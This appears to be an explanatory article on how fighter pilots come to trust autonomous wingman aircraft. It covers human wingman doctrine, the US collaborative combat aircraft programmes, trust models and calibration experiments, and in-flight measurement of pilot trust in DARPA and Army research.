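# Human trust in autonomous wingman aircraft

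## What a wingman does, and what the robot version is

An autonomous wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that flies beside crewed fighters and carries out tactical orders. A pilot in one of the crewed aircraft tells it broadly what to do, and onboard software works out the manoeuvres, sensor use and much of the rest. The US Air Force ordered two such jets into production in June 2026, and other countries have similar projects. The American services call theirs collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA.

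Psychologists, test pilots and engineers all study human trust in autonomous wingman aircraft. A pilot who lets a machine watch the sky behind her is trusting it to notice what a person would have seen there. She can make a mistake either by relying on a machine that does the job badly or by refusing one that does it well. Pilots have trusted each other with this job for more than a century, so this section describes human wingmen first.

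### The human wingman

Fighters seldom go into combat alone. The basic unit is a pair, in which the leader plans the mission and makes the decisions, and the wingman supports and protects the leader. In an early example on 9 August 1915, the German pilot Oswald Boelcke shot down a French aeroplane that was chasing his comrade Max Immelmann.

A single pilot sees poorly behind and below the aircraft, and sees very little besides the target while aiming. A wingman flying some way out to the side covers those blind areas and adds a second set of weapons. Aircraft in a formation watch for threats to each other and help defeat them, which is called mutual support. *Tactical Formation*, a U.S. Navy training text, calls lookout the "cornerstone" of mutual support, with leader and wingman coordinating their scans to cover the most sky and leave themselves time to react.

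The U.S. Air Force's *Employment Fundamentals T-38C/Introduction to Fighter Fundamentals (IFF)* (2009) is the manual for pilots learning to fight in the T-38C, a jet trainer. It describes mutual support as a "contract" within the flight that requires each pilot to know where the others are, how well they are performing, and what they and the enemy can do, so judging one's partner is part of the job. In discussing anxiety in combat, the Air Force tells students to build confidence in their aircraft, their wingman and their own ability to accomplish the mission.

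The wingman's duties are narrow. Vicars (2015), in *How to be a Great Wingman*, ranked his duties as an F-16 pilot: keep the leader in sight, hold the ordered position, shoot down the targets the leader assigns, and put his bombs on target. He could decide only how to carry them out. An engineer could almost use that list as a specification, though the tasks are harder to combine than they look. Colonel Robert Smith, who described wingmen's work in the Korean War, pointed out that a wingman has to look forward to stay with the leader and back to warn him. He expected wingmen to stay with the leader even if it meant missing an easy kill.

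The leader and wingman work out much of their contract on the ground. Under the U.S. Air Force's *F-16 Combat Aircraft Fundamentals* (1996), the leader must know the capabilities and limitations of every member of the flight, and wingmen fight "as briefed or when directed by the leader". In the trainer community, the wingman contacts the leader the day before the flight and may have to brief the weather, an emergency procedure and the threat. The leader then briefs the plan, the likely contingencies and the response to each, and squadron standards cover whatever the briefing leaves out. This preparation lets the two pilots say very little in the air. After landing they review the mistakes, and Vicars lists a willingness to hear criticism of one's own flying as one mark of a good wingman.

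### An attack from behind

The T-38C manual has a procedure for an enemy who appears behind the pair, where the Air Force considers a flight most vulnerable. The defenders have to turn nearly 180 degrees before they can shoot back. An attacker from behind also closes slowly and can fire for longer than he could from ahead or the side.

Suppose the leader, Eagle One, and her wingman, Eagle Two, are flying about a mile and a half apart at different heights. Eagle Two looks back past Eagle One's tail and sees an enemy fighter. He tells her to break left, meaning turn as hard as she can towards the attacker while releasing flares to draw off heat-seeking missiles. He then describes what he has seen as "left, seven o'clock, two miles, level." He gives the order first because she may not survive a delay, and she starts turning before she has seen the fighter herself.

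The enemy follows One. She calls that she is "engaged" and defensive, and Two answers "press". One now fights to survive and has the right of way. Two must avoid a collision, and must keep her in sight even if that spoils his own position against the enemy. He then looks for a shot, and after that for other enemies, while keeping track of fuel and the way out. He needs no permission to fire, but he must be sure that One will stay outside a ten-degree field of view around his aim until the missile arrives, which takes about six seconds for each nautical mile in a shot from behind. He may accept a smaller margin if she is about to die.

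The enemy then turns from One to Two. One calls the switch, Two declares himself engaged, One answers "press", and she has the shot. Once the enemy is down, the pilot in the supporting role picks a heading. Both aircraft leave at full power, nose low, and return to positions where the pilots can see each other.

One relied on Two's word alone when she gave up her speed in a maximum turn against an enemy she had not seen, stopped worrying about hitting Two, and let him fire a missile into the airspace where she was manoeuvring. Under their contract, when the leader calls "engaged", the wingman must accept the supporting role unless he has lost sight of her or accepting it would kill him.

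### How pilots judge a human wingman

Leaders do not trust every wingman that much. In a 2018 survey, 74 operational F-16 pilots, who averaged 1,700 flight hours, rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements said they would trust a human wingman who was unfamiliar and inexperienced, one who was unfamiliar but experienced, and one who was both familiar and experienced. Trust rose at each step, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance (F(1, 73) = 256.39, p < .001).

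The direction of the result is unsurprising, and the survey was limited. It had one item for each kind of wingman, all of them imaginary, and involved no flying. It had no item for a wingman who was familiar but inexperienced, so it cannot show whether knowing someone makes up for their lack of skill. The survey is more valuable for a warning that the researchers drew from it. An air force that wants to know whether a pilot and a robot make as good a team as two pilots will be tempted to compare them with an ordinary pair from a squadron. Those two pilots know each other, and the human wingman has a record, so trust ratings would favour the human for reasons that have little to do with how the machine performed in the comparison.

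The researchers proposed two ways to make the experiment fairer. One is to compare the robot with human pairs who have never worked together. The other is to give the machine a software agent that learns its pilot's preferences, and let pilot and machine train together first. Familiarity is a real advantage of human pairs, so a commander deciding what to send into combat next week could reasonably count it. The case for counting it is much weaker when judging what the machine could become after a year in the squadron.

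The same pilots answered questions about automation in general. Those with "all-or-none" beliefs, such as that an automated system is broken if it makes an error, were less comfortable with a system that assessed their mental alertness or changed its behaviour according to their brain activity. The questions described no particular system, and the study reports only correlations. Still, some of a pilot's distrust of a robot wingman may come from beliefs the pilot already holds about automation.

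It is unclear how experience and familiarity would carry over to software. Two aircraft running the same version should behave alike, so a pilot who has flown with one has learned something about the others. The next version may behave differently, which would make the whole fleet a little unfamiliar at once, and this does not happen with human wingmen.

### The aircraft as of December 2026

No CCA is in service yet. The Air Force currently aims for the first ones to arrive around the end of the decade (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Two designs are in production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. Their prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025 (AVweb, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*).

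The Air Force runs a separate competition for mission autonomy, the software that turns a pilot's order into manoeuvres, sensor use and other tactical action. It admitted both aircraft builders to a six-year pool of contracts for this software, and AVweb lists four other firms in the pool: Shield AI, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Collins Aerospace, which belongs to RTX. The company that builds the jet may therefore not be the one that writes its tactical software, so a pilot judging the Fury is judging both the airframe and whichever software it has on board that day.

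According to *500 adet harp uçağı için seri üretime geçildi*, a report in the Turkish daily Sözcü, the Air Force wants these aircraft to extend the range and capacity of its crewed fighters, and their roles include strike, reconnaissance, intelligence gathering and finding targets. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026) describes a YFQ-44A firing an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a simulated target on 15 July 2026. Anduril's software received the target data and a human operator authorised the shot. The Air Force has confirmed that a human operator always holds the authority to release a weapon.

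That rule changes the wingman's job more than it may seem to. Eagle Two did not need anyone's permission to shoot the fighter on his leader's tail. If Eagle Two is a CCA, a person must approve the shot, and if that person is Eagle One, she must do so while in a maximum turn.

F-22 pilots are expected to be the first to command CCAs from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions in flight and left the software to carry them out, ExecutiveGov reported. The number of CCAs one pilot will eventually command has not been settled. Trevithick cites past proposals ranging from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter. Flight leaders already have to know the capabilities and limitations of each member of the flight, and each additional CCA would add to that duty.

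The planned numbers have risen quickly. When the Air Force awarded the production contracts in June, it planned for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By September it was aiming for at least 500 by 2032, which Trevithick called a step up from recent plans in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026). Anduril completed its first Ohio-built Fury on 27 July after 126 days, on a line with a planned capacity of up to 150 a year, according to AVweb's *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*. The Air Force received a new FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September, as Singsit reported in *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (2026). The next month General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it build more, according to Trevithick's *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone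 Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* (2026). Squadrons may receive these aircraft in quantity within a few years, whether or not researchers have learned by then how pilots work with them.

The US Navy and Marine Corps have their own CCA programmes and coordinate closely with the Air Force, especially on common control systems, so that one service could take over another's aircraft in flight. Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat in Australia with the Royal Australian Air Force. China's Feihong company showed an upgraded version of its FH-97A, which it presents as a "loyal wingman", at the 2022 Zhuhai air show. France, Germany and Spain included uncrewed aircraft to accompany a crewed fighter in their joint Future Combat Air System project.

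### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People use "trust" to mean several things that need separate names here. Trust is a person's belief that an agent will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trustworthiness is how well the agent actually performs in a given situation. Reliance is what the person does, such as handing over a task, leaving it unchecked, or taking it back. When Eagle One broke left on a radio call, her turn was reliance and her opinion of Eagle Two was trust. His trustworthiness depended on whether there really was an enemy at seven o'clock and whether he would have noticed one.

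Pilots' trust in a machine, their reliance on it, and its trustworthiness do not always match. A pilot who distrusts a machine may rely on it anyway because she is outnumbered and has nothing else. Another may trust it and still do the work herself, out of habit or because the rules require it. Trustworthiness also varies with the situation, since an aircraft might hold formation faultlessly but miss a fighter against cluttered ground. So high trust scores on a pilot questionnaire do not show whether the machine deserves that trust, and a flawless test flight does not show that pilots will use the machine when they are frightened.

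Unlike an autopilot or a collision-avoidance system, a robot wingman is an aircraft that its owners can afford to lose, yet the pilot stakes her life and the mission on it. The Air Force plans to buy CCAs at about a third of the price of an F-35, according to Sözcü. Primary Ignition cites a trade estimate of around $4.5 billion for the first 150, or some $30 million each. At that price and with nobody aboard, a CCA could count as what planners call attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders accept losing it in combat.

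A human wingman's own life is at risk in the fight. The F-16 handbook says that if he does not get himself and his aircraft home, he has failed at a major part of the mission, and his leader can rely on his desire to get home as well as his discipline. A robot has no such stake. The contract between human pilots excuses a wingman from the supporting role if accepting it would kill him, but the owners of an attritable aircraft could remove that exception and order it to stay between the pilot and the missile. They could also sacrifice it to attack a target forty miles ahead, leaving the pilot with nobody behind her. The older nickname "loyal wingman" doesn't indicate which it will do, because that depends on its orders and software.

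### Earlier attempts to model and test pilots' trust

Air Force researchers worked on pilots' trust in machines well before anyone was building CCAs. In the 1990s they had in mind an "electronic crewmember", a decision aid in the pilot's own cockpit that would plan routes, combine sensor data and take over tasks when the pilot had too much to do. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, wanted the computer to predict how far the pilot would trust it at each moment and take on only as much work as that trust allowed.

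They began with an equation that John Lee and Neville Moray had published in 1992. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated industrial process with faulty automation and rate their trust in it on a scale from 1 to 10, and then fitted a formula to the ratings. With the coefficients multiplied out, it reads:

trust (now) = 0.570 × trust (before) − 0.740 × fault (now) + 0.296 × fault (before) + 0.062 × performance (now) − 0.013 × performance (before)

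Performance runs from 0 to 100, and faults have size codes from 1 (an error of 15%) to 4 (an error of 35%). A little over half of the previous trust carries over at each step. A fault of size 4 lowers trust by about three points immediately, and if it persists, trust settles about four points lower, not counting the effect of any lost performance. When the fault clears, trust recovers most of the drop in one step.

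Raeth and Reising thought a combat pilot would not regain trust so quickly, so they changed the model in three ways. They extended the fault scale to run from no error to total failure. They replaced the single previous value of faults and performance with a weighted average over a longer period, in which older events lose weight gradually for an experienced pilot and steeply for a novice. They also added danger, which is the probability that the circumstances could injure or kill multiplied by the probability that the hazardous event will occur. If these are 0.9 and 0.5, danger is 45%. Danger, past faults and lost performance, weighted equally, set a limit on how far trust can recover.

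They used the model to simulate a three-hour ground attack in a single-seat aircraft. The decision aid failed for five minutes as the aircraft entered the target area and for another five as it left. The experienced pilot's predicted trust fell to 46% of its maximum at the first failure and 45% at the second, while the novice's fell to 45% and then 42%. With seven failures, predicted trust fell to 19% for the experienced pilot and 14% for the novice. Afterwards, the novice's trust returned to 90% about 17 minutes sooner than the experienced pilot's, because novices forget sooner in the model.

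None of these numbers came from pilots. The core equation came from people running a much slower process in no danger, and the difference between novice and veteran follows from the weights that the modellers chose. Raeth and Reising acknowledged that no experimental data supported their extension of the fault scale, and that they had weighted the parts of the ceiling equally because they found no reason in the literature to do otherwise. They meant the model as a first step towards trials with pilots in a cockpit simulator. Its lasting contribution is a set of hypotheses for such trials to test, namely that repeated failures reduce trust more than single ones, that danger slows the recovery of trust, and that experience dampens its swings. Raeth and Reising also built a second model, which predicts how much of the workload the pilot would hand to the aid, based partly on trust. A pilot who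 had not regained trust in the aid could therefore still give it little work after it had become reliable again.

In May 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Air Combat Evolution. It set out to test how far pilots and software could trust each other in a dogfight, and then to move to simulated battles in which one pilot commands several drones, as Defense One reported in *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen*. DARPA promised methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" in the software's performance in combat. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because calibrating means matching trust to what the machine can do, which means lowering it if the machine fights badly. The programme later flew its software in a converted F-16, with pilots aboard who could take back control.

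## When a pilot should rely on the machine, and how trust is measured in the cockpit

A pilot with well-calibrated trust relies on a machine when it is more likely to succeed than the alternative, meaning whoever would otherwise do the task, even if the machine is not faultless. She overtrusts it if she gives it work that the alternative would do better, and undertrusts it if she withholds work that it would do better.

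### Counting the missions lost

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, described this choice with three probabilities, for a person who can either do a task by hand or leave it to a machine:

- P_auto is the machine's chance of success.
- P_man is the person's own chance of success.
- P_trust is the person's estimate of P_auto.

A person overtrusts the machine when she expects it to do better than she would but it does worse (P_trust > P_man > P_auto). She undertrusts it when she expects it to do worse than she would but it does better (P_auto > P_man > P_trust).

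Suppose a pilot and a machine can each search radar images for a missile launcher. The machine finds it on 90 missions in 100 (P_auto = 0.90) and the pilot on 80 (P_man = 0.80), but she saw the machine fail on two early flights and thinks it would find only 60 (P_trust = 0.60). Because of this undertrust, she does the search herself and fails on about 20 missions in 100, about ten more than the machine would have.

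Later she lets the machine search, sees a long run of successes and raises her estimate of P_auto to 0.90. Then the enemy brings in decoys that fool the machine but not the pilot, so P_auto falls to 0.60 while P_man stays at 0.80. Because of her overtrust, she keeps handing the search over, and about 40 missions in 100 fail instead of 20.

In both cases the loss equals the difference between P_auto and P_man. Her estimate of P_auto affects the loss only by determining who does the search. If she had estimated P_auto at 0.85 in the first case, her estimate would still have been too low, but she would have handed over the search and lost nothing.

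These inequalities assume that the pilot knows her own ability. Okamura and Yamada's full version allows for people who don't, by comparing P_trust with the person's estimate of her own chance of success. Suppose the pilot correctly puts the machine's chance at 0.85 but believes that she would succeed 90 times in 100, when the true figure is 80. She keeps the task and, on average, loses five more missions per 100 than the machine would. This counts as undertrust under the formula, even though she has judged the machine correctly. She needs to see her own record, because seeing the machine's would not correct her mistake.

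### A drone that got worse in a storm

Okamura and Yamada tested the idea on 194 members of the public, of whom 116 got far enough in the time allowed to be included in the results. Each person flew a simulated drone along a road, stopping at checkpoints to look for potholes. At each checkpoint they could let the drone inspect the road or examine the photograph themselves. The researchers told them that people got about 75% of inspections right by hand. In good weather the drone got 90% right. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%, which a gauge on the screen showed. People who inspected by hand during the storm got 86% right.

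With only the gauge, people inspected by hand 15% of the time before the storm and 22% during it, a difference small enough to be chance. Four other groups also received a warning when the software detected that they were overtrusting the drone. The warning was a red sign, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes or the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea." The sentence raised inspection by hand the most, from 17% to 63%.

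The three probabilities predict the results well. If people inspect by hand 22% of the time with 86% accuracy, and otherwise use the drone with 50% accuracy, they should be right 58% of the time overall. The group without warnings was right 60% of the time. The same calculation for the group that read the sentence gives 73%, and they got 72%. Both groups would have done better by ignoring the drone. The difference in accuracy between the five groups could have been due to chance, but the group that read the sentence was significantly better than the group without warnings on a separate measure of how well people told potholes from sound road.

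Some of the apparent overtrust may have been haste. The participants had eight and a half minutes, and the researchers expected an inspection to take 15 seconds by hand and 10 by drone. Okamura and Yamada doubted that haste mattered much, because participants switched to the slower manual inspection once warned. The participants were also in no danger, and a pilot whose life depends on a gauge may read it more carefully.

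The method has a drawback for air combat, where a pilot with a missile on the way may get only one choice. The software warned people only if they chose the drone during the storm and had also chosen it at one or both of the two previous checkpoints. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) points out that a method that waits for a sequence of choices cannot easily prevent the mistake.

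### Compared with whom?

The model fits poorly when the machine is a wingman, because the pilot often cannot do the wingman's task herself. While she is aiming, her chance of spotting an attacker behind her is so low that almost any machine would beat it, so the model would justify relying on almost any machine. It is more useful to compare the machine with a human wingman, or with no wingman if the squadron has nobody to send.

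Suppose that a robot wingman spots 70 of every 100 attackers approaching from behind in time, a human wingman spots 85, and a pilot flying alone spots 30. If a commander sends the robot in place of an available human, 15 more attackers get through. If no human is available and the commander leaves the robot behind because he distrusts it, 40 more get through. Whether to rely on the robot therefore depends on the alternative as well as on how well the robot performs. Much of this choice happens before take-off, when the pilot may have little say in it. In the air, she mostly chooses how often to check behind her, and each check takes time from other tasks.

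People also use machines for reasons other than accuracy, such as saving time or effort. Okamura and Yamada proposed multiplying P_man by a factor, γ, which is below 1 when a person is reluctant to do the task by hand. If P_man is 0.80 and γ is 0.7, the machine's chance of success has to exceed only 0.56, so relying on a machine with a 0.60 chance would no longer count as overtrust. They suggested finding γ through experiments in which people do two tasks at once. But a pilot who has grown tired of checking would also have a low γ. Because γ measures only how willing the person is, someone still has to decide whether the other work is worth the extra failures.

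A single success rate also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the machine makes. A robot wingman with a P_auto of 0.90 might miss one attacker in ten, or it might call for a hard turn when there is no attacker. A false alarm wastes speed and flares, but a missed attacker can get the aircraft shot down.

### Finding out how good the machine is

Judging trust calibration directly requires independent evidence of the machine's performance, according to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*. In the drone experiment, the researchers set the machine's accuracy themselves. Nobody can set the accuracy of a real wingman, and measuring it takes a lot of flying.

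In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022), a US Air Force colonel who directed the F-35's operational test team, compared establishing trust in air combat software with establishing trust in self-driving cars. He cited an estimate that a self-driving car would have to be driven 275 million miles to show that it was at least as trustworthy as a human driver. Car companies had 20 years, thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles. The Air Force had one test aircraft and very few flight hours for air combat software, and DARPA's programme was about to add two L-39 jets.

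A small number of test missions also leaves a wingman's true success rate uncertain. If it succeeds on all 50 test missions, the true rate could still be as low as about 94%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Under standard statistical conventions, showing that a machine with a 90% success rate outperforms a human with an 80% success rate would take around 200 trials of each. The trials would have to resemble the combat the pilot will face, and a software update could make earlier results a poor guide.

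Simulators can supply many more trials, but Javorsek warned that testers should expect the simulation to differ from reality. He proposed using whole squadrons of crewed aircraft to test autonomy, with a human watching the software. He also proposed counting flight hours per disengagement (each time the human switches the software off), as car companies do with miles.

The number of flight hours per disengagement depends on the pilot as well as the software. A nervous pilot will switch off software that was about to win, and a complacent one will leave bad software running. The number could rise because the software improved or because pilots stopped watching it. Testers would have to review each disengagement, and some of the flights without one, to see whether the pilot was right.

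### Questionnaires, behaviour and body signals

Researchers measure trust through questionnaires, behaviour and body signals. A typical questionnaire is the Trust of Automated Systems Test, in which people rate nine statements about how well the system performs and how well they understand it, each on a seven-point scale. Researchers also watch whether people take back control, accept a suggestion or check that the machine is doing its job. Body signals include heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance.

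Each way of measuring trust has a practical flaw. Okamura and Yamada considered questionnaires too intrusive for real work, and a pilot can hardly complete one during air combat. Measuring body signals usually requires special equipment. Behavioural measures require an action to observe, and a pilot who sits still while the machine works may trust it or may have forgotten about it.

Different measures of trust can also give conflicting results. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) found a "belief-behavior gap" among aviators, whose answers about trust were not enough to predict how they used automation. They were more likely to delegate changeable tasks, such as managing fuel or keeping a target centred, and to comply with the system's prompts when they had more to do.

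How much a trust measure shows about calibration depends partly on the experiment. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers usually test whether trust is appropriate by varying how trustworthy the machine is and measuring how much people rely on it. If the machine gets worse and people rely on it just as much, their trust is poorly calibrated. When the machine's quality never changes, researchers can still show that trust rose or fell, but it is much harder to show that it became better calibrated.

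### Measuring trust while software flies the dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme was meant to turn the pilot into a mission commander, who would choose targets and set strategy while software handled the manoeuvring. This would work only if the pilot trusted the software enough to look away. SoarTech, a software company, led the first phase of the trust research with support from Collins Aerospace, the University of Iowa and Raytheon, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*.

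Javorsek described a method that researchers were exploring to measure trust. The pilot does a commander's job in the cockpit during a semi-automated dogfight, while a tracker in her helmet records where she looks. If she trusts the software, she should get on with the job instead of repeatedly glancing up at the fight.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried this in the air. Nine evaluation pilots took part in an experiment with nine live-flight vignettes, each a short combat scenario. In these, an autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight within visual range, and the pilot monitored it while doing a mission manager's task. The researchers computed three possible indicators of trust as the flight went on:

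- whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy
- the share of her gaze that she spent cross-checking it
- her mental workload, from objective measurements

Highland and colleagues checked the indicators of trust against traditional questionnaires. The indicators improved on asking pilots afterwards because a fighter could in principle compute them during combat and respond to them. The researchers described this as the first real-time measurement of its kind in operationally relevant flight.

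They also acknowledged that they could not yet tell whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. The three probabilities explain why. Two pilots might each spend a tenth of their gaze checking the software and never switch it off, even though one has software that outperforms her nine times in ten and the other has software that will fly into the enemy's line of fire. Their trust readings would be the same, and only the software's record would show which pilot was right to rely on it.

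Workload is a particularly indirect sign of trust. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis at Iowa, Thompson (2022) studied how workload changes through the phases of air combat manoeuvring while software flies. Thompson looked for causes both in the cockpit and in the fight, such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. If a pilot's workload jumps when an enemy closes from behind, the jump may reflect the threat more than her trust in the software.

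Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, then tried to improve how pilots divide their attention. Pilots cannot do their other work if they watch the software all the time, but they may miss a dangerous mistake if they never watch it. During live combat manoeuvres, pilots did non-flying tasks related to the fight, with and without a new attention calibration system. The researchers tracked gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, the pilots performed their tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload.

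Because the experiment used simulated autonomy in a real aircraft, it provides little evidence of how pilots would respond to combat software making its own mistakes, though ACE did put such software in control of the X-62A, a converted F-16, in other flights. Greater trust is also desirable only if the machine is trustworthy. Smith and Schnell's finding that task performance improved and workload fell is more persuasive, because both changes would be useful whether or not the pilots had judged the machine correctly.

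All these pilots sat inside the aircraft that the software was supposed to be flying, so they could feel it turn and take over the controls. A pilot with a robot wingman can't feel it turn or take the stick, and may not be able to see it. To take back control, she would have to give it a new order or do its job some other way. To watch it, she would have to look at a display or a distant speck, so the same share of gaze might indicate a different level of trust. Researchers have since tried an in-cockpit trust score on pilots who command simulated CCAs.

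### Telling the pilot how far to trust

Measuring a pilot's trust in flight is useful if the aircraft can respond to the measurement. Taylor (2022), who worked on the ACE research at SoarTech, described a feedback loop for this in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*. The system continuously estimates the pilot's trust from sensor data and her behaviour. A separate assessor estimates how trustworthy the software is from its past performance in similar situations. If the two estimates differ, the cockpit changes what it shows her, sometimes to encourage her to trust the software less.

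SoarTech interviewed pilots, studied existing fighter displays and built three cues in virtual reality. They appeared in a simulated helmet display along with speed, altitude and the positions of other aircraft:

| Cue | What it showed | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Offensive, neutral or defensive, with the trend | The combat software |
| Win estimate | The chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, such as 75% | A separate assessor |
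| Manoeuvre | The direction and force of a turn some seconds ahead, with a spoken warning for hard turns | The combat software's plan |

The pilots who tried the display found the situation cue useful, and some asked to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. But the cue depends on the software's assessment of the fight. If the software has lost track of an enemy behind the aircraft, the cue could show "offensive" while the pilot is about to come under attack.

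The win estimate was meant to show the pilot P_auto, the software's chance of winning. It was hard to compute, and Taylor concluded that it would need to be reliable to be useful and should probably combine the software's own assessment with an outside one. A pilot told that the software has a 75% chance also needs to estimate her own chance from the same position. If she would win nine times in ten, she should take over, but if she would almost certainly lose, she should leave the software in control.

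The manoeuvre cue was not working fully during the evaluation. SoarTech expected it to matter more in real flight, where a hard turn can hurt a pilot who is looking down at a map, than in a virtual reality headset, where the pilot does not feel the turn.

The other lessons were about engineering. SoarTech depended on the makers of the combat software for useful, reliable data, and not all of their programs produced equivalent data. This could be a problem for CCAs, whose mission autonomy may come from several companies. The software also reassessed the fight many times a second, so SoarTech had to slow the display enough for a person to follow it. Slowing a display makes it readable but delays the information, and a few seconds matter when an enemy is about to fire. Taylor added that the display could damage trust even when the software was flying well.

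It is also unclear how often to show such cues. Taylor cited earlier research in which a running display of a machine's confidence in itself led to better calibrated trust than a single figure for its overall reliability. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, a running gauge was not enough. They suggested that their participants would have behaved differently with more time to learn how the gauge related to the drone's performance. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that monitoring constant information can also increase workload. Taylor concluded from the drone experiment that any kind of warning improved calibration, which somewhat overstates the result. All four warned groups inspected more by hand once the storm began, but only the group that read the sentence did so significantly more than the group without warnings.

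### Army aviators and automation that explained itself

A related U.S. Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), examined how much an automated system should reveal and whether it should ask before taking over a task. It tested 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, on a desktop program. Each aviator did four jobs at once: putting out warning lights, following radio instructions, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. Software estimated their workload and could take over any of the jobs. In every condition, the software scored about 80 out of 100 on three of the jobs and 85 on the moving circle.

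Each aviator flew four ten-minute sessions. In two, a transparent display showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the software would act, and let the aviator adjust how it made decisions. In the other two, an opaque display showed only the switches for each job. With each display, one session used voluntary handover, in which the software suggested a change and the aviator decided. The other used forced handover, in which the software took over jobs or returned them without the aviator's approval.

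Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparent displays raised workload (p = .002). They also concluded that voluntary handover improved trust (p = .002), whereas transparency did not. They recommended opaque displays and voluntary handover for demanding flying, with explanations available on request and forced takeovers kept for emergencies. The averages behind these conclusions are less tidy:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
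|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Predicting what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Rated performance of the automation (out of 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Gaze on the fuel job while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The workload result came from a statistical combination of ten measures. When the researchers tested the measures separately, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed reliably between displays, and both averaged better with the transparent display. The aviators' self-rated workload, heart signals and pupils showed no reliable difference. The aviators were also better at predicting what would happen next with the transparent display, although the report concludes the opposite, but they understood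 the current state of the tasks somewhat better with the opaque one. An air force would be unwise to remove explanations from its cockpits on this evidence alone.

The finding on voluntary handover is better supported, though narrow. Participants' questionnaire ratings of the automation barely changed, and the only individual measure that differed reliably was how much they watched the fuel task while the software ran it. They watched it less after choosing to hand it over, especially with the transparent display.

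The aviators may have watched the automation less because they trusted it. They may also have watched it less because they handed the job over at a moment when it needed little attention, which they could do only when the choice was theirs. Watching less also doesn't show that their trust was better calibrated, because the automation's quality was the same throughout. Someone who stops watching a system that scores 80 out of 100 could be trusting it too much.

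Voluntary handover would suit a pilot who wants a CCA to search an area for her, but not one who is being attacked from behind. In that case, the wingman orders her to turn before she has seen the enemy, and if it waited for her consent, the order might come too late.

### Trust during 200 hours of flying

Most of these experiments were short, while a squadron would work with its machines for years. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023. Ribbit, a Canadian company, had fitted a two-seat Challenger 2 light aeroplane with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. A pilot aboard or on the ground could take over.

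Two test pilots and three engineers watched recordings of their own flights and rated their trust in the software from 0 to 1. They also rated their trust threshold, the amount of trust they needed at that moment to leave the software in charge. When the threshold rose above their trust, they intervened.

The threshold varied with the phase of flight. It was low during taxiing, when the aircraft was slow and little could go wrong. It rose during take-off, when any sudden dip of the nose just after leaving the ground alarmed the pilots even if the aircraft was safe. The test pilot's hand hovered over the switch to disengage the software. The threshold was highest during landing. In cruise, the software always held its course more precisely and flew more smoothly than the test pilot, and trust slowly rose to a higher level.

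Some interventions had little to do with safety. The software braked and accelerated more gently than a person, so one test pilot sometimes got impatient and taxied by hand. During tests that shook the aircraft to measure its stability, the pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software had finer control. They knew that P_auto was higher than P_man and still preferred manual control, so better information about the software would not have changed their preference.

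The threshold also makes it harder to measure trust by counting disengagements. A pilot who takes over on landing may trust the software as much as she did an hour earlier but need more trust to leave it in control near the ground. Comparing disengagements during a missile attack with those during a patrol would likewise mistake the effect of danger for distrust.

The ratings have obvious weaknesses. Raters assigned them afterwards from recordings of tests that were not designed to study trust, and five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit. Wang and colleagues said the models they used could help interpret behaviour but could not predict trust numerically, and they called for experiments with controlled, repeatable manoeuvres.

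## Automatic ground collision avoidance and the trust of fighter pilots

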